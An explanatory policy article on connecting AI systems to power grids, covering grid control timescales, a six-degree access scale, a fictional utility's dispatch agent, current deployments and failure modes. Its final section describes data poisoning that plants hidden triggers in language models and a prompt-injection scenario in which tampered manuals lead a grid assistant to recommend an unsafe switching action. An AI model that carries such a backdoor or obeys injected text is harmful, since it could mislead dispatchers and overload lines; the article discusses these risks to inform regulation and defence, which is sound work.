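# Should AI developers be allowed to connect their systems to the power grid and other critical infrastructure?

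## How a power grid is controlled and what connecting an AI system means

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water and communications whose failure would seriously harm public safety, security or the economy. Most of these systems depend on the electrical grid. Energy companies have used artificial intelligence for decades, according to Kroposki (2025) in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* lists short-term demand forecasting with neural networks as one of the earliest uses of machine learning in the industry.

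Newer general-purpose models, trained by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can read an operating manual, write code and work other software. A utility could give such a model live grid data, or let it command equipment. A legislator, a regulator or the utility's own board decides whether to allow this, and much of that decision depends on how long a person has to catch a mistake before it affects a generator or a power line.

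### Why supply must match demand at every moment

Power lines store no electricity, so generators must produce, at each instant, what customers are using plus what the network loses as heat. The generators on a connected network turn in step, and the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) describes each such network as a single large machine. The document is from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage network and large generators, together called the bulk power system. North America has four of these connected networks, one each in the east, the west, Texas and Quebec.

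A power grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz, depends on how fast its generators spin. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. Small deviations happen all the time and correct themselves, partly because many motors use less power when they turn more slowly. A large deviation can lead to cascading outages and damaged equipment.

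NERC compares the grid to pumps filling an open water tank whose level must stay within tight limits while customers draw from it. But a real water utility has hours of supply in its tanks, and a gas company has some in its pipelines, while the energy in spinning generators can cover a large loss of supply for only seconds. Staff at a water utility usually have longer to notice a bad command than staff at a power company, which is one reason to treat power as the hard case.

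### Control actions, from milliseconds to a day ahead

The fastest controls are devices beside the equipment that act without an operator. Protection relays that detect a short circuit signal a breaker to open within tens of milliseconds. Under-frequency relays cut off preselected customers within fractions of a second to a few seconds after the frequency drops to a set value. Governors, which work on a generator roughly as cruise control works on a car, respond in milliseconds to seconds. In a trace from the western grid that NERC reproduces, the frequency hit its lowest point about ten seconds after a large generator dropped out, too soon for anyone in a control room to have diagnosed the fault and acted on it.

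Governors stop the fall, but they leave the frequency off its target. Automatic generation control brings it back. This is software in the control room of a balancing authority, the organization responsible for matching supply and demand in one area. It works from measurements that arrive every two to six seconds, calculates how far the area is out of balance, and sends plants signals to raise or lower output. The number it works on is the area control error, or ACE. Leaving out a small correction for faulty meters, NERC's formula is:

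ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's agreed share in supporting the frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, and is negative by convention. NERC gives the example of an area that has bought 300 megawatts but is taking in 310, with a B of −50 and the frequency slightly high at 60.01 hertz. Imports count as negative exports, so the first part is −10. The second part adds 5, which makes the ACE −5 and means the area should be generating 5 megawatts more. No one approves each of these signals, but a dispatcher watches the running result and makes manual adjustments over the following minutes.

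The layer above this is economic dispatch, a calculation that looks for the cheapest set of plant outputs that does not overload the network. Its full name is security-constrained economic dispatch. Grid operators that run wholesale markets update their plans every few minutes and instruct plants to meet actual demand, according to *Energy Markets*, a primer from FERC, the US federal energy regulator. In Texas the interval is five minutes, and *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), training material from the state's grid operator, ERCOT, lists economic dispatch and automatic generation control as the two main real-time processes.

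Commitment, the choice of which plants will run, comes first, usually the day before. Plant owners offer power for each hour of the next day, and the grid operator picks the lowest-cost mix that can meet expected demand. The operator has to choose in advance because some plants need hours to start. *System and Market Operations* (Ela, Chen and Gillain) describes centralized commitment and five-minute dispatch as standard features of the American market design.

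How much a person can supervise grid control depends on how fast each part of it acts. Relays and governors act too fast for supervision in real time, so engineers make their decisions beforehand, when they choose the settings. With automatic generation control, a person can watch and take over if the signals look wrong. Day-ahead commitment leaves hours for review. In five-minute dispatch, a person has time to read a proposed change and refuse it on a quiet afternoon, but five minutes may not be enough in a storm. Kroposki, who directs the power systems center at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US Department of Energy laboratory, describes alarm floods of 1,000 an hour, or more than 80 every five minutes. He also says help is needed most in emergency operation, such as during the Texas freeze of February 2021, when demand reached 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak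 of 57 and an extreme one of 67. Dispatchers would therefore want an AI system most when they had the least time to check its output.

### Operational technology, SCADA and the Purdue levels

Engineers separate the computers that run equipment, called operational technology (OT), from the information technology (IT) used for office work such as email, billing and payroll. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. Although IT faults can be costly, a fault in OT can directly affect physical equipment, for example by opening a breaker.

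The two OT systems that matter most here are SCADA and the energy management system (EMS). SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, links the control room to remote equipment. It brings in readings and sends out commands to open a breaker or change a plant's output. The EMS is software that uses those readings to estimate the present state of the whole network and check what would happen if a given line or generator failed. It also usually contains the automatic generation control described above, so an AI system that can reach the EMS may need only one more permission to control the generators.

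The Purdue model sorts these systems into levels, from field devices at level 0 up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the lead cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. The guidance matches each level with AI uses, some established and some only potential. One use from each level follows.

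| Purdue level | What sits there | An AI use at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying the data on which engineers train predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | A small pre-trained model that spots anomalies on the spot |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Early detection of equipment trouble, with an alert to staff |
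| 3, site-wide supervision | Data archives, operations management systems | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and enterprise IT | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows |

The agencies' table does not mention the EMS. Since it oversees a whole network, level 3 is the natural place for it.

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data the operator has exported from the OT network. An AI agent built on a language model would break that pattern if it adjusted generators, because it would send commands down to levels 2 and 1. The agencies advise limiting such active control without a person in the loop. They also warn that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of some equipment. A large, remotely hosted model is therefore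 poorly suited to the work of a relay or a governor, and the current disputes concern decisions that take minutes or longer.

### Forecasting models, language models and agents

The term "AI" covers very different systems. A narrow forecasting model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as temperature, hour and recent demand, and can only return a number. The next day the utility can compare that number with what happened, and after a year it has a good record of how wrong the model tends to be.

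A large language model responds to requests in ordinary language, and the range of possible requests has no clear limit. Engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers, which makes it harder to establish a track record. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on critical infrastructure, distinguishes "frontier" AI from narrow AI by its ability to adapt to context, reason across different kinds of information, and use outside tools.

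An AI agent is software that uses a model to choose actions and carry them out through such tools. The model may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. It becomes part of an agent when someone builds software around it and gives it accounts and passwords. A regulator can therefore learn little from the model's name about what it can do on a particular network.

The wording of a rule matters because a ban on "AI in the control room", read literally, would remove demand forecasts that utilities have relied on for years.

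### How a developer's model reaches the control room

Three parties stand behind any connection. The AI developer trains the underlying model. The vendor sells control equipment or software, sometimes with a developer's model inside. The operator is the utility or grid company that runs the infrastructure and answers for its safety. (The people at the desks are control-room operators, which is a different sense of the word.)

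Often, someone other than the developer will connect an AI system to the grid. For example, a vendor might pay a developer for access to a model, build an assistant on it, and ship the assistant as a feature of its next EMS release. The operator has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer. The operator and the developer have no agreement with each other, even though the operator's control room staff now use the developer's model to answer questions.

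AI could realistically reach the grid through vendors' products. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that OT vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict grid frequency, and that some of these products may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell operators to ask vendors where the models are hosted, which suggests that operators don't always know. Thapa and colleagues also use a vendor's product as their realistic case of AI in grid operations, in which a transmission operator deploys an assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the layout of the grid.

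AI systems can also enter grid operations informally. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff adopt without approval or review. If an engineer pastes alarm messages into a public chatbot during a disturbance and follows the reply, the engineer has brought a developer's system into grid operations without anyone in charge approving it.

It also matters where the model runs. If the developer hosts it, each request leaves the utility's premises, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. Running the model on the utility's own machines avoids both. Kroposki's laboratory wants its control-room assistant to work on-premise, and even on a laptop. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files, a utility can use it without the developer knowing.

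### Six degrees of access

"Connected" is too imprecise a word for a rule, so this reference uses its own A-to-F scale, shown below. An operator or agency that adopts the scale would have to write it into its own documents.

At degree A the system sees no live data. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., has a tool of this kind called HyperQ. The tool, which came out of a partnership with Google's Tapestry project, reviews applications from power plants that want to join the network. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, says it checks, for example, whether applicants have proved that they control their site. An error in this review can waste staff time or delay a project, but it can't trip a line.

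At degree B, the AI system also has read-only access to live data, and it returns estimates, forecasts or warnings. One example is a model that predicts the next hour's load from current demand and weather. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists better forecasts among the benefits of machine learning.

At degree C, the system advises staff on what to do. For example, eGridGPT, the assistant from Kroposki's laboratory, uses language models and a digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid) to make recommendations to control-room operators. The operators still enter any commands themselves.

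At degree D, the system prepares the command and a person approves it. The same laboratory has designed an alarm tool that works this way. In Kroposki's illustration, the tool displays a warning that the frequency is falling, with a yes-or-no prompt to redispatch generation. Other prompts there are less consequential, such as an offer to re-run a simulation. A single tool can thus mix requests that don't affect the grid with requests that change power plants' output, and the person answering sees the same two choices each time.

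At degree E, an agent acts without approval but within fixed limits. It might, for example, raise or lower the output of named plants by up to a set number of megawatts in each interval. Automatic generation control already acts without approval, but it uses a formula that engineers can write on one line. Degree E is new because a general-purpose model, whose answers can vary, picks the command instead.

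Degree F is open-ended control. The agent gets a goal, such as keeping the system stable, and chooses which breakers to open or which customers to cut off. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, said in October 2026: "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." Kroposki doesn't propose it either, but his list of future control-room functions includes automation "especially in emergency condition", which is a step from D towards E when there is the least room for error.

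The boundaries between these degrees are not always clear. If a degree B forecast feeds directly into the dispatch calculation, it changes the output of power plants without anyone reading it first, so whoever grants read-only access should ask where the system's output goes. It is also safer to grade a connection by what its account permits than by how the system is marketed. A system meant only for advice should count as E or F if it logs in with an account that can also send commands.

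### A running example: relieving an overloaded line

Calder Transmission, a fictional company, runs high-voltage lines and is also the balancing authority for its area, so it can instruct power plants directly. Its EMS vendor offers an add-on AI agent that would relieve overloaded lines by adjusting generation every five minutes. The agent is built on a developer's general-purpose model and hosted on the developer's servers. The vendor proposes degree E.

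Suppose a line with a limit of 500 megawatts is carrying 525. Calder can reduce the flow by changing where power enters the network. It can't command the excess onto another line, because power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. Suppose also that each extra megawatt from a western plant adds 0.4 megawatts to the line, and each extra megawatt from an eastern plant removes 0.2. Calder lowers the western plant's output by 50 megawatts and raises the eastern plant's by 50. The flow changes by (−50 × 0.4) + (50 × −0.2), or −30 megawatts, which brings the line down to 495. Total generation stays the same, so the frequency hardly moves. If the commands went to the wrong plants, the flow would instead rise to 555 megawatts.

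Conventional dispatch software already solves problems of this kind while respecting the limits, so Calder's board should ask the vendor what the agent adds. The board also has options the vendor did not offer. It could accept the agent at degree C, where the agent suggests the 50-megawatt shift and a dispatcher carries it out, or at degree D, where the dispatcher only confirms the shift. It could also give the agent access only to past records.

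The policy question for Calder, and for anyone who regulates it, is which developers' systems the company may connect, at which degree of access, and on whose authority. The choice of system involves both the model and its developer, which may be a company that Calder has no contract with. The degree of access determines what a failure could physically do. As for authority, Calder's board might approve the agent, a regulator might have to license it, or a legislature might have ruled it out for every utility in the country. The feature might also arrive switched on in a routine software update, without anyone having decided to allow it. Permission for one developer's model to give advice at degree C should not carry over to its successor, or to the same model at degree E.

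## What AI already does on power grids and the case for allowing it

Calder would be following other utilities, which already use AI for office work, inspections, forecasts and outage prediction. These uses are mostly degree A or B, though some utilities are also trying AI assistants for their staff, at degree C. There are few public accounts of AI commanding equipment, and the clearest describes a system built for a single task. The evidence of benefit is strongest for forecasts. Anyone who wants to let a general-purpose model send commands has to argue mostly by analogy.

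### New York's inventory of utility AI

On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations. The order so far mostly collects information, though Walton (2026) called it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The companies had until November 16 to file a written inventory. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), they must then report twice a year and say whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

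The commission has made public mainly its reasons for asking. In its order, quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, it warns that AI systems can hallucinate, suffer from configuration errors and cyberattacks, and show "functional brittleness", meaning that they may fail abruptly in conditions they were not built for. The commission presents these as potential risks to safety and reliability, not as incidents in New York. Its chairman, Rory Christian, also said that some of the work had already benefited New Yorkers. The commission plans to judge the companies' AI policies against common governance frameworks, which will test whether their procedures are sound but not whether their outage models are accurate.

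The order defines AI as any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), quotes the same definition from US federal law. Demand-forecasting software from the 1990s would qualify, which does little harm in an inventory. A regulator who requires a similar inventory should also ask what each system's account is permitted to do.

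Other states have started to ask similar questions. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general petitioned the state's utility regulator to review utility companies' use of AI, according to *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (Roman, 2026). *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026) describes a proceeding, opened in March, that instead looks at how AI could help deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. The Arizona proceeding covers the daily operation of plants and distribution systems, so it could reach degrees D and E.

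### Deployments by degree of access

The table draws on the New York order, ERCOT's August 2025 paper, the Idaho report and a list from the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. An auditor who could inspect the accounts might change some of the degrees, which are based on short public descriptions.

| Use | Who uses it | Degree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
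| Summarizing emails and minutes, drafting operating procedures | Public power utilities | A | American Public Power Association |
| Analyzing drone data to manage vegetation | New York Power Authority | A | Utility Dive |
| Freeing up grid capacity for large new customers | National Grid, with GridCARE | A | Utility Dive |
| Supporting field inspectors who wear augmented-reality glasses | Dairyland Power Cooperative | A, or C if it advises on live equipment | Stewart and colleagues |
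| Predicting outages and electricity use | New York utilities | B | Utility Dive |
| Forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads | ERCOT | B | ERCOT |
| Detecting anomalies in market prices | ERCOT | B | ERCOT |

Even degree A deserves some care. If a language model makes a mistake in drafting an operating procedure and no engineer checks the draft properly, a dispatcher may follow the mistake months later. The error can then affect the grid even though the model was never connected to it.

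ERCOT's two forecasting targets, battery charge and the demand of large flexible loads, show why grid companies want better predictions. A gas plant can run for as long as it has fuel, while a 100-megawatt battery with 50 megawatt-hours left can run at full output for only half an hour. An operator who counts on that battery for the evening peak needs to know how much charge it will have by then. Large flexible loads are customers, such as some data centers, that can cut their use sharply when power is expensive. Temperature and time of day, the usual inputs to a demand forecast, don't predict the timing of these cuts well.

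Degree C was mostly an aspiration two years ago. *AI in Power Systems* (2024), from ISON, a network of system operators, described tailored assistants that would answer employees' questions about company policies and desk procedures, but automated decision support was still at the research scoping stage. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM wrote that AI had enormous potential but that realizing it would take time.

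The federal government now funds such tools. The Genesis Mission, a research program led by the US Department of Energy, made its first large round of awards in July 2026 and has 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Most are not about the grid. Those that are include tools for grid operations, faster interconnection studies and real-time support for operators, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). Real-time support would be degree C, while the scenario-planning tool described in ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) is degree A. NLR, the laboratory where Kroposki works, won 12 awards, including one for optimizing utilities in Alaska (NLR, 2026). These are research grants, and a utility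 board can't yet treat them as evidence that the tools work.

### Who supplies the models

Google is the AI developer most visible in these deployments. Besides its part in PJM's HyperQ, it is partnering with Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, on AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive. This kind of forecasting does not require a general-purpose model.

Stewart and colleagues describe three ways for AI to enter a utility. The utility can build a system itself, buy a product with AI already in it, or install a field device, such as a smart meter, that contains a model. Large utilities can test several tools on their own testbeds. Small ones usually buy products and often lack the bargaining power to get them changed. Many adopt AI despite risks they recognize, because they don't want to miss the savings.

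Dairyland, a cooperative that supplies power to rural utilities, launched a private generative AI platform called VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. Those that buy it get a supplier that knows their business, but they also rely on Dairyland's judgment about the model.

### Closed-loop control

In closed-loop control, software measures the state of a system, acts on it, measures the result and acts again, with no person between the steps. Degrees E and F are closed-loop. Some current grid uses may already qualify as E, but public descriptions are unclear about whether the software acts on its own. For example, Stewart and colleagues note that grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening switches, which would be degree E if the software opens them itself.

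Demand response raises the same problem. In these programs, customers reduce or shift their use when the grid is short of power. Utility Dive lists demand response among the current uses of deep learning, along with the pooling of small resources such as home batteries. A model that only predicts how many customers will respond is at degree B, but one that sends the signals is at E. Such a connection can do more harm than the size of each device suggests, because 50,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each add up to 250 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power plant.

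The best-documented example of AI in closed-loop control is a system that ran the cooling of Google's data centers, which Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described in 2018. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data center's local control system then checked that choice against its own limits before carrying it out. Staff could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent.

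This design is close to what Calder's vendor proposes, including the five-minute interval and the remote hosting. It shows that a developer's model can hold degree E in an industrial plant and save energy. But those neural networks predicted a few quantities and could not be prompted into a different task, as a language model might be. A cooling mistake would also slowly warm one company's servers, while a bad dispatch command can overload a line within seconds and affect customers of other utilities.

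The US Energy Department judged in 2024 that autonomous control of the grid was unlikely soon, and so far that has been correct. None of the deployments described above gives a general-purpose model control of grid equipment, and PJM's chief strategy officer ruled out autonomous operation as recently as October 2026. But the models have improved much faster than utilities have changed their practice, so a board could receive an offer at degree E, as Calder's did, before it can learn from the record of any comparable utility.

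In September 2025, China's energy authorities called for at least five specialized large models to be in use by 2027 across power grids, generation, coal, and oil and gas. The target does not distinguish models that advise dispatchers from models that issue commands, so a foreign regulator can't infer from it that China has found it safe to let models issue commands.

### Measured gains and projected ones

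Some of the best data on AI in power grids comes from wind forecasting. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research combined weather models with machine learning to build a forecasting system for Xcel Energy, a utility with many wind farms. The center reports that the average forecast error fell from about 17 percent in 2009 to about 10 percent in 2014, saving tens of millions of dollars. AI was not the only cause, since the system also had better weather models and more data from turbines. Still, the error figures are hard to inflate because they come from comparing forecasts with what the wind then did.

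In 2019 Google reported that DeepMind's forecasts, made 36 hours ahead for 700 megawatts of capacity at Google's own wind farms, had raised the value of the power by roughly 20 percent. That gain was measured against selling the power without committing in advance to when it would be delivered. A wind farm that already used a conventional forecast to make such commitments would have gained less.

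A more accurate demand forecast saves money because grid operators keep spare generation ready in case the forecast is wrong. Suppose Calder's demand averages 4,000 megawatts and a new model cuts the average error from 3 percent to 2.5 percent, or from 120 megawatts to 100. If Calder could then hold 20 megawatts less in reserve, at $10 per megawatt per hour, it would save 20 × $10 × 8,760 hours, or about $1.75 million a year. Real savings could be much smaller, because operators size their reserves for bad days, and a model can improve on average while doing no better in an ice storm. Calder should ask the vendor for the model's largest errors as well as its average error.

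The most useful measurements of outage time come from automation that uses no modern AI. Many distribution lines have switches that can locate a fault, cut off the damaged section and feed the healthy sections from a neighboring line. In 2014 the Energy Department reported on five utilities that had installed such systems. In the best cases, the number of customers interrupted in an outage fell by 45 percent and the total minutes of interruption by 51 percent. Closed-loop control therefore has value on a grid, and conventional software can already provide some of that value. The gain that matters to Calder is whatever the AI agent adds beyond that.

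The largest promises concern how long it takes to study new connections. Before a new power plant or data center connects, engineers simulate how the network would behave with it. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year project to build a model that could simulate one billion such scenarios in 24 hours, a goal nobody has yet reached. Even if the laboratory succeeds, customers will connect sooner only where the simulations were causing the delay, rather than missing paperwork or a shortage of transformers.

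Many other claims about AI on the grid are forecasts in the same sense. ERCOT writes that machine learning can bring "transformative changes" in prediction, risk reduction and decision-making. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to identify potential equipment problems before they affect customers. Both may well be right, but before relying on such statements, a board would need to know how many problems the software found, how many it missed, and how many crews went out on false alarms.

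### Grids are getting harder to run

Much of the argument for allowing AI on the grid starts from the grid's complexity. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, manages about 1,250 generating units, and wind and solar make their combined output less predictable. Checking what would happen if any one unit failed would take about 1,250 simulations. Checking every possible pair would take about 781,000, and every group of three about 325 million. Engineers therefore choose the combinations they consider credible, and control-room software simulates those repeatedly. This process, called contingency analysis, can miss a dangerous combination that isn't on the engineers' list.

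A fast AI model could screen far more combinations and pass the worrying ones to a conventional simulator for an exact answer. The simulator would correct any false alarms, and a missed danger would leave the operator no worse off than before, provided the operator still runs the old list as well. This use needs only degree A for planning, or B in the control room.

The grid's complexity also makes operators' work harder. In 2022 CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in network operation, which lists data overload and the growing mental load on control-room operators among the challenges of operating a network. Stewart and colleagues write that the mix of consumer and industrial choices on the grid now exceeds what people can process. They give the example of data centers, whose power demand changes with the computing they do.

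An assistant at degree C could sort alarms, find the relevant procedure and suggest what to check first. In August 2025, ERCOT saw language models in this supporting role, with expert oversight. It listed their weaknesses as limited training on power systems, missing safety guardrails, poor adaptation to physical principles, cybersecurity risks and probabilistic outputs. Newer models probably have smaller gaps in knowledge, but their answers can still vary.

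ERCOT also discusses methods for explaining a model's output, which can help a dispatcher decide whether to follow its advice. A counterfactual explanation shows which change in the inputs would have changed the recommendation. In Calder's case, the assistant might report that it would not have suggested lowering the western plant's output if the line's reading had been below 500 megawatts. The dispatcher can then check that reading against another meter, which is much faster than redoing the whole analysis.

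The complexity argument supports degree E less strongly. If staff no longer understand the grid well enough to run it, they can't easily tell when an agent is running it badly. Stewart and colleagues themselves warn that the trend could condition people not to understand the system on which the AI depends. They conclude that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection, may need a fallback and manual operation, while low-consequence products, such as customers' energy reports, can tolerate more automation. A legislator who accepts the complexity argument should therefore also pay for training, so that staff can still work without the tool.

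### Control-room operators make mistakes too

Critics of AI sometimes overlook the mistakes people make in running the grid, such as those before the blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated it, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed that afternoon, and the control-room staff didn't realize it for more than an hour, while lines were sagging into trees and failing. At the regional coordinator, an analyst had fixed a problem with the program that estimates the state of the network and then forgot to switch its automatic runs back on.

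People made mistakes that day while working with broken tools. An independent system with read-only data could have warned them that lines were out and that the alarm screen had stopped showing new alarms. That supports degrees B and C, as long as the new system doesn't depend on the software that failed. It doesn't show that an agent in control of the generators would have done better, since the agent might have read the same faulty data.

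A fair comparison for degree E also has to account for how many decisions the human and the agent each make. Suppose a Calder dispatcher makes ten manual adjustments a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, or about four a year. An agent that sends a command every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, or about 105,000 a year, so at the same error rate it would make about 105 mistakes. To match the dispatcher's total, it could err only about once in 29,000 decisions. These totals don't measure harm directly, because many of the agent's commands would be small, and so would many of its mistakes. But an agent that a vendor has shown to be "as accurate as a human" on a set of test cases may still be less safe in the job.

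Degree D works only if the dispatcher checks each command, but during an alarm flood the dispatcher may approve commands by reflex. The argument from human error therefore also applies to the approval step.

### Attackers can use AI

Supporters also argue that utilities need AI to defend themselves, because attackers will have it whatever the regulator decides. If an attacker can use AI to look for weaknesses around the clock, a utility with a small security team will struggle to keep up by hand. Stewart and colleagues expect competition between the United States and its adversaries to increase the risk of espionage and AI misuse, and they treat security as a condition of bringing AI into the grid.

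AI used to defend the grid mostly needs to monitor it. One method ERCOT describes is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and then reconstruct data. Engineers train it on readings from normal operation, so it reconstructs familiar patterns closely and unfamiliar ones poorly. A large error can trigger an alert. The cause might be a failing sensor, an unusual day or an intruder who has changed a setting, and a person has to find out which. The model needs a copy of the data but not the ability to send commands, so this is degree B.

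AI can also search a utility's own software for flaws. A security team can run this search on a test copy, at degree A. The hardest case is an attack that moves faster than staff can respond. A defender might then want software to cut off an infected computer without waiting for approval. That is a real argument for a form of degree E, but the permission can be very narrow. The agent could be allowed to disconnect an office laptop or close a remote login, with no access to generators or breakers.

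Every AI tool also adds accounts, data links and suppliers that an attacker can exploit. One article in a Utility Dive collection for the power industry reports that companies are failing to keep up with the spread of AI inside their own networks, which gives hackers ways in. A defensive tool with broad control rights could become an attacker's best route to the equipment. The security argument is therefore strongest for monitoring tools that can't send commands, and it hardly supports an agent like the one Calder's vendor is selling, which has no defensive purpose.

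### Use has already begun

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations compared the technology to a "genie" that cannot be put back. This is hard to dispute as a description of industry practice. Utility Dive quotes Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, as saying that executives who were skeptical of AI even five years ago now use it in innovative projects. Staff may also turn to public chatbots without approval if their employer offers nothing better.

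A regulator who accepts this has good reason to require inventories, as New York did, and to make approved tools available at degrees A to C. A utility that gives its engineers a reviewed assistant on its own machines at least knows which model they are using and what data it receives. Refusing all such tools would probably lead some engineers to use them without the utility's knowledge.

The genie comparison doesn't fit commands, though. An employee can simply open a chatbot on a phone, but an agent can't adjust a power plant until somebody gives it an account, opens a network path and accepts its signals at the plant. A utility can decline to take those steps, and few seem to have taken them for a general-purpose model. Calder would give up little by starting its vendor's agent at degree C. It could compare the agent's suggestions with what its dispatchers and existing software did, and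 after a year it would have its own figures instead of the vendor's.

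## How one connected AI system could cause harm

A connected AI system could cause physical harm in four main ways. Its output can be wrong, an attacker can manipulate it, staff can trust it too much, or it can take a harmful action that nobody asked for. The first three could happen with ordinary models. The evidence for the fourth comes mainly from security tests in 2026, in which AI agents attacked real organizations.

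Overload is a common way for a failure to spread across a transmission network, whatever caused it. An overloaded line heats up and sags. If it touches a tree, relays disconnect it, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

### Errors, drift and rare events

Language models sometimes hallucinate, which CISA and ASD's ACSC describe as fabricating a plausible but false response. Suppose a Calder dispatcher asks an assistant for the limit of the line carrying 525 megawatts, and it answers 550 when the limit is 500. The dispatcher sees no reason to act, so the line keeps heating. An answer of 5,000 would do less harm, because the dispatcher would notice the error. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They mean physical safety, so the advice covers questions such as whether a line is dead before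 a crew touches it, but probably not routine demand forecasts.

Drift happens when conditions no longer match a model's training data. Suppose Calder's agent learned from past records that each megawatt from the western plant adds 0.4 megawatts to the overloaded line, and each megawatt from the eastern plant removes 0.2. Calder then opens a new line nearby, which halves both figures. The agent orders the same 50-megawatt shift as before and predicts that the flow will fall by 30 megawatts, to 495. It falls by only (50 × 0.2) + (50 × 0.1), or 15 megawatts, so the line stays above its limit, at 510.

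Conventional dispatch software recalculates the figures from the current layout of the network, so it avoids this error as long as staff keep its map up to date. An agent that reads the meter five minutes later can also correct itself. Drift is harder to catch in a model that predicts something rare. The agencies give the example of a system meant to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. If that system drifts, the plant's staff may not find out until a generator fails.

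Rare events are a problem even when nothing has drifted. If a severe ice storm hits Calder's area once in 20 years on average, there is about a 77 percent chance (0.95 to the fifth power) that five years of records contain none. A low average error can also hide a failure during a storm. A forecast that is off by 2.5 percent in ordinary hours and by 15 percent throughout a 72-hour storm still has an average error of only 2.6 percent for the year. But with demand at 4,000 megawatts, a 15 percent error is 600 megawatts, as much as a large power plant produces, and it comes when Calder has the least capacity to spare.

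The agencies warn that false alarms can also do harm by causing unnecessary downtime and distracting control-room operators, who may then make mistakes.

A wrong forecast becomes dangerous at degree B if it feeds straight into dispatch, and a wrong recommendation becomes dangerous at degree C. At degree E, the agent can repeat a bad command every five minutes until somebody notices. The agencies' table of risks doesn't estimate how often these failures occur, so a board would need the vendor's own error records, including those from periods when lines were out of service.

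### Manipulated data and documents

Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. A poisoned model can behave normally until a chosen phrase or pattern appears. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. The experiment didn't test whether poisoning could make a model give one particular piece of bad advice about a power line, which would be harder.

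An attacker can also target what the model reads instead of the model itself. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a manual. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the document as one stream of text, and it doesn't always distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Sometimes the attacker can mislead the model without hidden instructions, by putting a false statement in a trusted document.

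Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe how such an attack might unfold at the transmission operator in their example. The operator's vendor-supplied assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, vendor advisories and internal procedures. While the grid is under stress, an attacker tampers with one of these sources or with an update to the model. The assistant then recommends a diagnostic step or a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The dispatcher, who is short of time, worn down by alarms and missing some of the facts, accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure.

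Thapa and colleagues don't specify the switching action, but a simple one would be enough to overload a line. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 500 megawatts, carry 300 each. The assistant recommends opening the first so that a crew can inspect it for a suspected fault. Nearly all of its power moves to the second line, which then carries close to 600. The same step would be safe at night, with 200 megawatts on each line, and a dispatcher may well have taken it many times.

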